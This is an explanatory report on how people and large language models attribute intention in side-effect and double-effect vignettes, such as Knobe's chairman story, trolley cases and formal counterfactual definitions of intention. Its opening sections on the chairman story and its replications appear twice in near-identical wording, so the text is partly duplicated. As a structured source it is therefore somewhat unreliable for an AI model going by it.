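# How large language models attribute intention in side-effect and double-effect stories

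## How people judge intention and side effects

Intention attribution is the judgment that a person intended an outcome or brought it about intentionally. People rely on such judgments when they assign blame, for example when they forgive someone for stepping on their foot by accident but not for kicking it. Most legal systems rely on them too. The judgments are difficult for side effects, where someone pursues a goal knowing that something else will happen as a result. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that person brings about the side effect intentionally. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers and psychologists have put the question to ordinary people, mostly by giving them very short stories to read. Researchers now give the same stories to large language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. They want to know whether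 a model's answer depends on what the person in the story was aiming at, what the person foresaw, or whether the outcome was good or bad.

Researchers compare language models' answers with people's answers to vignettes. A vignette is a short written story, followed by a question, in which a researcher can change one feature while keeping the rest fixed. Suppose a farmer floods his barn to drown the rats that eat his grain, knowing that the water will also ruin his neighbour's cellar. Saving the grain is his end. Drowning the rats is his means, an outcome he needs in order to reach that end, so his plan fails if the rats escape and come back. He aims at both the end and the means. The ruined cellar is a foreseen side effect, because he expects it but his plan would work just as well if the cellar stayed dry. An outcome's moral valence is whether it is morally good or bad, and at first sight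 this has no bearing on whether the outcome is an end, a means or a side effect.

### The chairman story

Before 2003, philosophers disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Alfred Mele held that they never do, while Michael Bratman allowed that they sometimes do. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had concluded, in earlier work with the psychologist Bertram Malle, that ordinary people call an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, withdrew that conclusion based on an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park.

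Each of them read one of two stories. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can make. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The help version differs only in replacing "harm" with "help" and the vice-president's "but" with "and". The chairman's goal, his stated indifference, and the confidence of the forecast are the same in both versions, and the forecast comes true in both.

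Most people who read the harm version (82%) said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while 23% of those who read the help version said he intentionally helped it. People judge bad foreseen side effects to be intentional more often than good ones, a pattern researchers call the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

To test whether the result was specific to stories about companies, Knobe tried a military story on 42 more people in a park. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top. In one version he knows that the order will put the men in the enemy's line of fire, and in the other he knows that it will take them out of it. In the first version, 77% of participants said that he intentionally put the men in danger, while in the second, 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it. The two versions differ in several sentences, so they are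 less closely matched than the chairman pair. Participants also rated how much blame or praise the man deserved, from 0 to 6. Over the two experiments, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suspected that people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones because they give more blame than praise, which is one of several competing explanations.

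He was cautious about drawing philosophical conclusions from the percentages, because even if most people call a side effect intentional, they might be wrong. This hardly matters for comparison with a language model, since the first question is whether the model's answers resemble people's, and people give this answer very reliably.

### How well the result holds

Many psychology findings from those years have failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings, testing each on about half of a pool of 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 were significant in the original direction. The median effect size, measured as Cohen's d, fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Cohen's d is the difference between two conditions in standard deviations of individual answers, where 0.2 counts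 as small and anything above 0.8 as large.

The chairman story, by contrast, produced a larger effect in the replication than in the original study. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) later gave many of the same surveys to a language model. Their paper, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, lists the effect as d = 1.75 in the Many Labs 2 data and 1.45 in Knobe's original. The replication's estimate is also much more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.70 to 1.80, compared with 0.79 to 2.77 in the original.

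The effect also persists when the participants or the story change. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017) reviews replications across age groups and cultures, with other protagonists and side effects, and with readers who saw the harm and help versions together and so could notice that they were treating them differently. In the paper's first study, 141 online participants rated their agreement that the chairman acted intentionally on a scale from 1 to 7. The median answer was 7 for harm and 1 for help.

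Nearly all of this work used people who were easy to recruit, such as students, park visitors and users of paid survey sites. The best estimate for a whole population comes from *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026), which placed the chairman story in a long-running German household survey and analysed 2,295 respondents from a random sample of the population. In the harm version, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. This gap of 82.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2) is larger than the 59-point gap among Knobe's park visitors. No earlier study of the original chairman story found a higher share for harm, and only one found a lower share for help.

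The German wording differed slightly from Knobe's. The researchers had to shorten the story to meet a word limit, so an unnamed executive makes the suggestion and the chairman no longer says "at all". They translated "intentionally" as *absichtlich*, which they see no reason to think works differently, and kept the "but" and the "and". The cuts could account for some of the difference from the American figures, and so could culture.

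The sample was large enough for Schmidt-Petri and colleagues to also examine who departs from the pattern. The table shows the change in the probability of a "yes, intentionally" answer associated with each characteristic, in percentage points, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic | Harm version | Help version | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrant | −9.6 | +10.7 | 20.3 narrower |
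| Child under nine at home | −1.4 | +11.6 | 13.0 narrower |
| Member of a religious community | −5.3 | +1.8 | 7.1 narrower |
| Managerial position | +4.6 | −6.0 | 10.7 wider |
| Woman | +2.5 | −2.2 | 4.7 wider |

The difference for women is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Second-generation immigrants answered much like other Germans, and none of the Big Five personality traits predicted the intention judgment. When the characteristics are combined, the statistical model predicts 71.2% for harm and 42.9% for help among religious first-generation immigrant men with young children, but 96.6% and 1.3% among native women in management with no religious affiliation. I would not rely on the last two figures, and the researchers themselves say their sample is too small for claims about the second group.

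## How people judge intention and side effects

Intention attribution is the judgment that a person intended an outcome or brought it about intentionally. People rely on such judgments when they assign blame, forgiving someone who treads on their foot by accident more readily than someone who kicks it. Most legal systems rely on them too. The judgment is difficult for side effects, where someone pursues a goal knowing that something else will happen as a result. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the person brings about the side effect intentionally. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers and psychologists have put the question to ordinary people, mostly by giving them very short stories to read. Researchers now give the same stories to large language models to find out whether a model's answers depend on what the person in the story was aiming at, what the person foresaw,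 or whether the outcome was good or bad.

Researchers compare the models with people, so this report covers human judgments first, beginning with a few terms. A vignette is a short written story, followed by a question, in which a researcher can change one feature and keep the rest fixed. Suppose a farmer floods his barn to drown the rats that eat his grain, knowing that the water will also ruin his neighbour's cellar. Saving the grain is his end, and drowning the rats is his means, an outcome he needs to reach that end. He aims at both, and his plan fails if the rats swim away and come back. The ruined cellar is a foreseen side effect. He expects it, but his plan would work just as well if the cellar stayed dry. An outcome's moral valence is whether it is morally good or bad, which seems to have no bearing on whether the outcome is an end, a means or a side effect.

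### The chairman story

Before 2003, philosophers disagreed about whether people ever bring about side effects intentionally. Alfred Mele held that they never do, while Michael Bratman held that they sometimes do. The philosopher Joshua Knobe had concluded, in earlier work with the psychologist Bertram Malle, that ordinary people call an effect intentional only when the agent was specifically trying to bring it about. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) withdrew that conclusion based on an experiment with 78 people in a Manhattan park.

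Each person read one of two stories. In the harm version, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will raise profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. The help version replaces "harm" with "help" and the vice-president's "but" with "and". Nothing else of substance changes. In both versions, the chairman has the same goal, hears an equally confident forecast, says he doesn't care about the effect on the environment, and sees the forecast come true.

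In the harm version, 82% of readers said the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while 23% of those who read the help version said he intentionally helped it. People call bad foreseen side effects intentional more often than good ones, a pattern researchers call the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

The result might have been specific to how people think about companies, so Knobe tried a military story on 42 more park visitors. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top. In one version he knows that the order will put the men in the enemy's line of fire, and in the other he knows that it will take them out of it. 77% said that he intentionally put the men in danger, and 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it. The two versions differ in several sentences, so they are less closely matched than the chairman pair. Participants in both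 experiments also rated how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, from 0 to 6. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suspected that people called the harmful side effects intentional more often because they gave more blame for them than praise for the helpful ones, which is one of several competing explanations.

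He was cautious about drawing philosophical conclusions from the percentages, because even if most people call a side effect intentional, they might still be wrong.

### How well the result holds

Many psychology findings have failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tried to replicate 28 of them, testing each on about half of 125 samples that together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size, measured as Cohen's d, fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

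The chairman story, by contrast, produced a larger effect in Many Labs 2 than in Knobe's original study. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), who later gave some of the same surveys to a language model, list the effect as d = 1.75 in Many Labs 2 and 1.45 in the original in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. The larger sample in Many Labs 2 also gave a much narrower 95% confidence interval, 1.70 to 1.80 compared with 0.79 to 2.77.

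The effect also persists when the people or the story change. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (Díaz, Viciana and Gomila, 2017) reviews replications across age groups and cultures, with other protagonists and side effects, and with readers who saw the harm and help versions together and so could notice that they were treating them differently. In the paper's own first study, 141 online participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the chairman acted intentionally. The median rating was 7 for harm and 1 for help.

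Most of these studies used people who were easy to recruit, such as students, park visitors and users of paid survey sites. A much better estimate for a whole population came only in June 2026, when Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) published *Quantifying the Knobe effect*. They placed the chairman story in a long-running German household survey and analysed 2,295 respondents from a random sample of the population. In the harm version, 90.5% said that the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help version. The gap was 82.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 85.2), compared with 59 among Knobe's park visitors. None of the earlier studies of the original story that the researchers collected found a higher share for harm, and only one found a lower share for help.

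The wording differed slightly from Knobe's. To meet a word limit, the researchers trimmed the story so that an unnamed executive makes the suggestion and the chairman no longer says "at all". They translated "intentionally" as *absichtlich* and see no reason to think the two words work differently. The translation kept the "but" and the "and". The trimming and culture could each explain some of the difference from the American figures.

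The sample was large enough for Schmidt-Petri and colleagues to also examine which people depart from the pattern. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of answering "yes, intentionally" associated with each characteristic, after controlling for the others.

| Characteristic | Harm version | Help version | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrant | −9.6 | +10.7 | 20.3 narrower |
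| Child under nine at home | −1.4 | +11.6 | 13.0 narrower |
| Member of a religious community | −5.3 | +1.8 | 7.1 narrower |
| Managerial position | +4.6 | −6.0 | 10.7 wider |
| Woman | +2.5 | −2.2 | 4.7 wider |

The difference for women is significant only at the lenient 10% level. Second-generation immigrants answered much like other Germans, and none of the Big Five personality traits predicted the intention judgment. Predictions vary widely when the characteristics are combined. Among religious first-generation immigrant men with young children, the statistical model predicts that 71.2% would judge the harm intentional and 42.9% the help. Among native women in management with no religious affiliation, it predicts 96.6% and 1.3%. These subgroup estimates are less certain than the main result, because the analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the many comparisons. The researchers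 also say that their sample is too small for firm claims about groups as narrow as the women managers. Removing every personal characteristic from the model does not worsen its fit, because nearly all of its explanatory power comes from which version of the story a person read.

On a scale from 1 to 6, blame for the harm averaged 5.18 and praise for the help averaged 2.44, much as one would expect from Knobe's data. But even respondents who said that the chairman did *not* act intentionally rated his blame at 3.70 and his praise at only 2.32. People evidently blame someone for harm that they don't think he caused intentionally, so a blame rating can't be used as a measure of whether they judged the act intentional.

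### The principle of double effect

A much older tradition uses the line between aims and side effects to decide what people may do. Under the principle of double effect, a harm may sometimes be permissible as a foreseen side effect although it would be wrong as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that he intends to save his own life and not to kill. Later Catholic writers turned this into four conditions, all of which must hold:

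1. The act is in itself morally good, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. The good effect is weighty enough to justify accepting the bad one.

Many modern versions add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives and keep the harm as small as possible.

In a standard example from military ethics, one bomber attacks civilians to break the enemy's morale, and another attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will kill civilians nearby. Both are certain to kill the same number of civilians. Defenders of the principle of double effect condemn the first bombing because killing civilians is part of how it is supposed to work, but they may accept the second.

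Under the principle of double effect, a harm isn't excused just because it was foreseen rather than intended. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she sincerely aims only to relieve it, because the benefit is far too small to justify the harm. The principle also doesn't depend on the idea that intending harm is always wrong. Surgeons, for example, amputate limbs to save lives. In non-absolute versions of the principle, harm as a means simply requires a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect.

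### The lever and the footbridge

Psychologists usually use trolley cases, which philosophers invented in the 1960s and 1970s, to test whether people judge in line with double effect. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the lever case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. Both acts kill one person and save five. In the lever case, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the one person's death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, so the harm to him is usually considered a means of saving the five.

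Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, gave such dilemmas to a large number of people online. In their lever story, a passenger changes the trolley's course. Of their respondents, 89% judged that act permissible and 11% judged the push permissible (d = 2.50). They found little variation with gender, age or education.

When Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 6,842 people, 71% accepted the diversion and 17% accepted the push. The effect (d = 1.35) was about half the original size but still very large for the field. Most participants said they already knew the task, and the effect was somewhat smaller among them (d = 1.20) than among newcomers (d = 1.47).

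The contrast between the lever and the footbridge overstates how much people care about whether harm is a means or a side effect, because pushing a man is also a physical assault and pulling a lever isn't. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, notes that more people accept the sacrifice when the agent drops the man onto the track with a button instead of shoving him, though in most studies they still accept it much less often than pulling the lever. A second pair of stories from the 2007 study also compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect. In that pair, 56% accepted the harm as a means and 72% accepted it as a side effect, a gap of 16 points, compared with 78 for the lever and footbridge.

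Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, also point out that following a moral rule in a standard dilemma always means doing nothing. A person with a rule against killing therefore gives the same answer as someone who just prefers not to act. This is a serious objection to inferring anyone's moral theory from their verdict on the footbridge case. It is a weaker objection to inferences from the difference between verdicts on the two cases, since both offer the same choice between acting and doing nothing.

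Philosophers disagree about whether the harm in the footbridge case is a means of saving the five. The man's body has to be in the trolley's path, but his injury does nothing for the five, and the pusher would presumably be glad if he survived unhurt. Fitzpatrick explains that, on a strict account of intention, the pusher intends only to put the man in front of the trolley and foresees that this will kill him, so double effect no longer separates the footbridge case from the lever case. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some answer that a harm so closely tied to the means counts as intended. Others, following Warren Quinn, focus instead on whether the agent deliberately involves a person in the plan. Anyone who labels a story "harm as a means" and scores answers against that label has taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without realizing it.

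Participants in trolley studies of this kind judge whether an act is permissible, not what the agent intended, and they seldom mention intention unprompted. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, tested three principles: harm is worse when caused by action rather than omission, as a means rather than a side effect, and with physical contact rather than without it. When people explained their judgments, they generally appealed to action and contact, but not to the distinction between means and side effects.

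The chairman story also complicates double effect, which requires a judgment about intention that doesn't already depend on whether the act was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test case in which someone diverts a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track worker. Many would say that this person meant to kill the worker, but that a bystander who diverts the trolley to save five people did not, although the death plays the same causal role in both stories. If moral disapproval can lead people to judge a side effect as intended, then a correlation between "intended" and "impermissible" doesn't show which judgment came first.

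### How a language model takes part

In a vignette experiment with people, researchers randomly assign each participant to one version of the story, so a reliable difference in the answers must come from what the researchers changed, including anything else that changed with it, such as "but" replacing "and". Careful studies also screen their participants. Díaz and colleagues recruited 180 people for the study described above and dropped 39 because they failed attention checks, already knew the chairman story, or had guessed what the experiment was about.

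A language model takes part through text alone. The researcher sends it the story, the question and usually an instruction about the form of the answer, and a program records the reply. The model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each possible next token *i* it computes a score *z*ᵢ, and a setting called temperature, *T*, governs how the scores become probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ / *T*)

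If only "yes" and "no" are possible and "yes" scores one point higher, the probability of "yes" is about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Near zero, the model almost always gives the most likely token, and at very high temperatures every token becomes about equally likely. Drawing a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling, and it is why the same model can give different answers to the same question.

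Researchers therefore repeat the question many times. Park and colleagues ran each of their surveys about 1,000 times on an OpenAI model, using a fresh call for each run and the default temperature of 1, and discarded replies that matched none of the permitted answers. These runs are closer to 1,000 draws from a single set of probabilities than to answers from 1,000 participants. Researchers can use them to estimate very precisely how that model tends to answer that exact wording, but not how it would answer a differently worded story or how another model would answer.

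The model's training also matters. A base model (some papers say "pretrained") has learned only to predict text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Researchers therefore typically write the story and question as a document that stops where the answer should go, then sample a continuation or compare the probabilities of the possible answers. A fine-tuned model, which is what most chatbot users encounter, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give replies that people prefer. This training changes the probabilities, and it can change them as much for moral questions as for any others. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version on the same vignettes is one way to find out where a pattern in the answers came from.

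It is harder to screen models for familiarity with the chairman story than it is to screen people. A participant who knows the story can say so, but a model's answer about whether it has seen the story is poor evidence either way. Its training text may contain the story many times, often with Knobe's percentages. An answer that matches the human majority on the original wording could therefore reflect only text about the experiment, which is a good reason to test models on unpublished stories.

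## What answers would show that a judge follows aims, foresight or moral valence

A person or a language model could reach the same answer to a single vignette in many ways, so it helps to work out in advance how a judge with only one concern would answer. Imagine three such judges, each asked whether the person in a story brought about an outcome intentionally. The aim judge says yes only if the person acted in order to bring the outcome about, as an end or as a means. The foresight judge says yes whenever the person expected the outcome. The valence judge says yes whenever the outcome is bad, whatever the person knew or wanted.

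| Case | Aim judge | Foresight judge | Valence judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen harm, as a side effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseen help, as a side effect | No | Yes | No |
| Unforeseen harm | No | No | Yes |
| Harm as a means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help as a means | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two rows come from the chairman story. An example of unforeseen harm would be a version of that story in which nobody warned the chairman about the environment. An example of help as a means would be a politician who pays off a town's medical debts solely to win its votes.

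Most people say that the chairman's harm was intentional and his help was not. A pure aim judge would call neither intentional and a pure foresight judge would call both intentional, so people fit neither. A pure valence judge would give the same answers as most people, but so would a mixed judge who counts as intentional everything a person aims at, plus any bad outcome the person merely foresees. These two judges disagree only about unforeseen harm, which the mixed judge calls unintentional, and help as a means, which the mixed judge calls intentional, so the chairman story alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

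The table also helps identify language models that give the same answer whatever the story. A model that always answers yes agrees with the foresight judge in four of the five cases, differing only on unforeseen harm. A model that always answers no agrees with the aim judge in three. All three judges answer yes to harm as a means, so that case does little to tell them apart, even though it looks like the obvious test of whether a model understands intention.

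Even a full set of five answers would not show why valence matters to a judge. A bad outcome might change what "intentionally" means to the judge, or it might change what the judge believes about the person's wishes. To tell these apart, we need a more exact idea of what aiming at something means.

### A counterfactual test for aims

Roughly, a person intends an outcome if, knowing it would happen whatever he did, he would not have had sufficient reason to act. If the farmer with the rats learns that tonight's storm will drown them whatever he does, he no longer has a reason to flood his barn. If he learns instead that the storm will ruin his neighbour's cellar whatever he does, he still floods the barn, because the rats are still eating his grain.

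Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, turned this idea into a definition. They represent a decision as an influence diagram, a network with nodes for the person's choices, states of the world, and what the person values. Solving the diagram gives the best policy, the choices with the highest expected utility. An intention is a smallest set of nodes, at the values the person foresees under that policy, whose removal would change the policy. Departing from the default choice slightly lowers utility, so a person with nothing to gain does nothing. In the lever case, diverting the trolley is still the best policy if you remove the man on the side track from the diagram, but not if you remove the five people on the main track. The person who pulls the lever therefore intends to save the five but not to kill the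 one.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, fix outcomes in place instead of removing them. Let *a* be the act, *O* a set of outcome variables, and *a*′ any alternative in a chosen reference set, such as doing nothing. The test is whether

EU(*a*) ≤ max EU(*a*′, with *O* fixed as *a* would leave it)

where EU is expected utility and the maximum runs over the alternatives. If this holds for *O* and fails for every smaller set within *O*, the person intends to affect everything in *O*.

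The definition tests sets of outcomes because people often have more than one sufficient reason to act. For example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where two people he wants dead are having lunch. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so testing one death at a time would give the absurd result that he intends neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so under the definition he intends both deaths.

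Under a further clause, the person intends the value of a variable that has the highest expected utility among those he thinks possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and she intends the cure even if the patient dies during the operation.

Suppose the extra profit is worth 10 units of utility to the chairman, and that the effect on the environment and the act of starting the program are each worth 0. Starting is then worth 10. If we fix the environment as harmed whatever he does, not starting is worth 0, so he still has his full reason to start, and he doesn't intend the harm. If we instead fix the profit as gained whatever he does, not starting is also worth 10, so he no longer has a reason to prefer starting, which means he does intend the profit. Changing "harmed" to "helped" changes none of these values, so on this definition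 the chairman intends neither the harm nor the help, as the aim judge would say.

The result depends on taking him at his word when he says he doesn't care. Suppose he has a slight preference, worth one unit.

| What the chairman would like | Harm version | Help version |
|---|---|---|
| No preference about the environment | Doesn't intend the harm | Doesn't intend the help |
| A better environment (help +1, harm −1) | Doesn't intend the harm | Intends the help |
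| A worse environment (harm +1, help −1) | Intends the harm | Doesn't intend the help |

In the middle row, starting the helpful program is worth 11. Fixing the profit alone makes not starting worth 10, so he still has a reason to start. Only fixing both the profit and the help removes that reason, so he intends both. If starting also had a drawback of one unit or more, fixing the profit would be enough, and he would intend only the profit. A chairman with a mild fondness for nature therefore produces the opposite of the human pattern. Only the bottom row, where the chairman has a grudge against the environment, matches what most people answer. Either readers suspect the chairman of a similar grudge, or they mean something by "intentionally" that these definitions don't capture, and psychologists have argued for both explanations.

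The definitions also give odd results in some cases. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, that person also intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a single variable suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is the problem of closeness from the footbridge case, and here it becomes a choice of variables that the definitions don't settle.

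Another example is a student who values good grades and a job at 10 each and studying at −1, where the grades will get her the job. Under the definition, she intends the grades but not the job, because fixing the grades also gets her the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. Definitions that need such additions are a good guide to how a judge that consistently follows aims would answer simple stories, but a poor guide for complicated ones.

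The distinction matters in practice for software that acts on people's instructions. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, adding that she knows it means a night in Frankfurt airport. An hour later, a direct flight drops to the same price. An assistant that follows her aims tells her about it, because she would clearly have chosen the direct flight at that price. An assistant that treats every consequence she foresees as something she wants keeps the stopover, and might look for another one next time. Her foresight still matters, because it shows that she has accepted the stopover and won't be surprised by it, but it doesn't show that she wants it. An assistant that reasoned about wants the way people talk about the chairman would be stranger still, because it would treat the night in the airport as wanted and a free upgrade as incidental.

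### "Intentionally", "intended" and "knowingly"

Researchers ask whether someone did a thing intentionally, intended it, acted in order to bring it about, or did it knowingly. People's answers depend on which of these questions they are asked, even though the four sound nearly interchangeable.

Intending to do something and then doing it isn't always enough for people to say it was done intentionally. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Cova's review of the experiments, describes a story in which Jake desperately wants to win a rifle contest and has to hit the bull's-eye to do it. When Jake is an expert shot, 79% of people say that he hit it intentionally. When his hand slips and the wild shot lands in the bull's-eye anyway, 28% do. Jake intends to hit the target in both versions, but in the second he has no control over whether he does. People require less control when the act is bad.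 If Jake shoots his aunt to inherit her money, 95% say that the skilled Jake killed her intentionally, and 76% still say so when the fatal shot was a fluke. A judge that follows aims would therefore need a rule about luck before it was fit for real use, and moral valence would be a factor in that rule too.

The chairman story shows the reverse, since people call the outcome intentional although the chairman apparently didn't intend it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues likewise describe foreseen consequences as brought about "intentionally" while denying that the person intends all of them.

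In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) suspected that people call the harm intentional only because a yes-or-no question doesn't let them choose a more accurate description. They asked readers of the harm version whether it was most accurate to say that the chairman harmed the environment willingly, knowingly, intentionally or purposefully. 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally".

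A result from Cova casts doubt on this seemingly strong objection to the side-effect effect. When Cova used the same method on a version in which the chairman harms the environment as a means to his goal, people again rarely chose "intentionally", although almost every philosophical account says that we bring about our means intentionally. The problem seems to be that the method asks for the best description. Few people would choose "rectangle" as the most accurate word for a square, but that doesn't show they think squares aren't rectangles.

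People may also interpret the question differently depending on the outcome. Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, found that when a side effect is harmful, but not when it is helpful, readers take the question to be whether the agent acted intentionally, knowing the effect would follow. How participants defined the question consistently helped to explain their answers. If the question is whether the chairman acted intentionally and knew harm would follow, he clearly did, and a "yes" has little to do with whether he aimed at the harm.

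If researchers ask a model whether the chairman *intended* the harm and compare its answer with the percentage of people who said he caused it *intentionally*, a difference could come entirely from the wording. Questions phrased with "in order to", which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used with their participants, are a much more direct test of judgments about aims.

### Why bad outcomes change people's answers

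One explanation is that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, without believing it, because denying it would sound like letting him off. If so, the effect should disappear once people can condemn him in some other way. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported in 2021 that it does. Readers of the harm version rated a statement that the chairman didn't act intentionally but did act knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. They agreed with it about as much as readers of the help version agreed with a plain denial that he helped intentionally.

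Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, doubted that agreeing with this long statement meant agreeing with each part of it. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with "responsible" or "not responsible". People saw all four at once, so they could express disapproval without choosing "intentionally". Still, 52% ranked "intentionally, and responsible" first, compared with 21% for "not intentionally, but responsible". In another study, 54 people rated whether the chairman was responsible and blameworthy before rating whether he acted intentionally. They still tended to say that he did, and none of them affirmed the responsibility while denying the intention. These samples are small, but the results are evidence against the idea that people say "intentionally" only to avoid excusing the chairman.

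Sytsma and colleagues also found that when people rated all four statements together, exactly half agreed with two that seem to conflict: that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and is responsible, and that he did *not* harm it intentionally but is responsible. They speculate that "intentionally" may have a wide sense, which requires only knowledge and blame, and a narrow sense, which requires wanting the outcome or choosing it as a means. The word "but" might then prompt the narrow sense. This explanation requires people to switch senses within a single screen, but it would fit an earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, in which people who denied that the chairman acted intentionally tended to cite his motives, while people who affirmed it tended to cite what he knew.

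In another family of explanations, people mean what they say, but blame distorts their judgment. They want to condemn the chairman, so they find intention where there was none. Some versions attribute this to an emotional reaction, but people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, whose emotional responses are weaker, show the effect too. The asymmetry also appears without blame, which is a harder problem for any version based on it. In a variant that Cova describes, the new program lowers or raises sales in New Jersey. Most people say that the chairperson lowered the sales intentionally, and most say that she didn't raise them intentionally, yet they don't blame her more for the drop than they praise her for the rise. People may be responding to a broader kind of badness than moral badness, such as whether an effect goes against what a person in that position should be trying to achieve.

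Guglielmo and Malle offer a simpler explanation, which is that people attribute different wishes to the chairman in the two versions and judge his intention accordingly. The story says that he doesn't care, but readers don't fully accept this, and they rate him as wanting the harm in one version more than he wants the help in the other. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, notes that in general, when someone does something she believes will cause harm, people tend to infer that she wanted the harm.

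A judge can follow aims correctly and still give answers that vary with the outcome, because the outcomes people are willing to accept are evidence of what they want. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave 100 online participants trolley stories about a man called Hank, with strangers or his brother on the tracks, and asked whether he had thrown the switch in order to kill those on the side track. Participants said so most often when he saved no more people than he killed, or when the person he killed was his brother. The researchers modelled an observer who starts out thinking it unlikely that Hank wants anyone dead and then updates on what he does. The model had a handful of adjustable parameters, and its predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97.

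This evidence is probably not strong enough in the chairman's case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 chairmen 5 would enjoy harming the environment, 35 wouldn't care, and 60 would refuse to start the program. A chairman who goes ahead must be one of the first 40, so the probability that he wanted the harm rises from 5% to 12.5%, while the probability that he doesn't care rises from 35% to 87.5%. A reader learns almost nothing from a chairman's decision to start the *helpful* program, since hardly any chairman would refuse. The decision is therefore better evidence that he wanted the side effect in the harm version, but it mostly supports his own statement that he doesn't care.

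Guglielmo and Malle's own data also suggest that perceived desire doesn't explain the whole human asymmetry. They wrote a version in which the chairman is delighted to help the environment, and participants rated his desire for the outcome about as high as in the harm version (3.67 for help and 3.55 for harm). Cova points out in *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument* that 87% still called the harm intentional, while only 56% called the help intentional. *Can the Knobe Effect Be Explained Away?* (Cova, Lantian and Boudesseul, 2016) is among the later papers that report the same result. The remaining gap of 31 points is about half of the 59 that Knobe first found in the park. The comparison is rough because the participants and stories differ, but it suggests that perceived desire accounts for a good part of the asymmetry.

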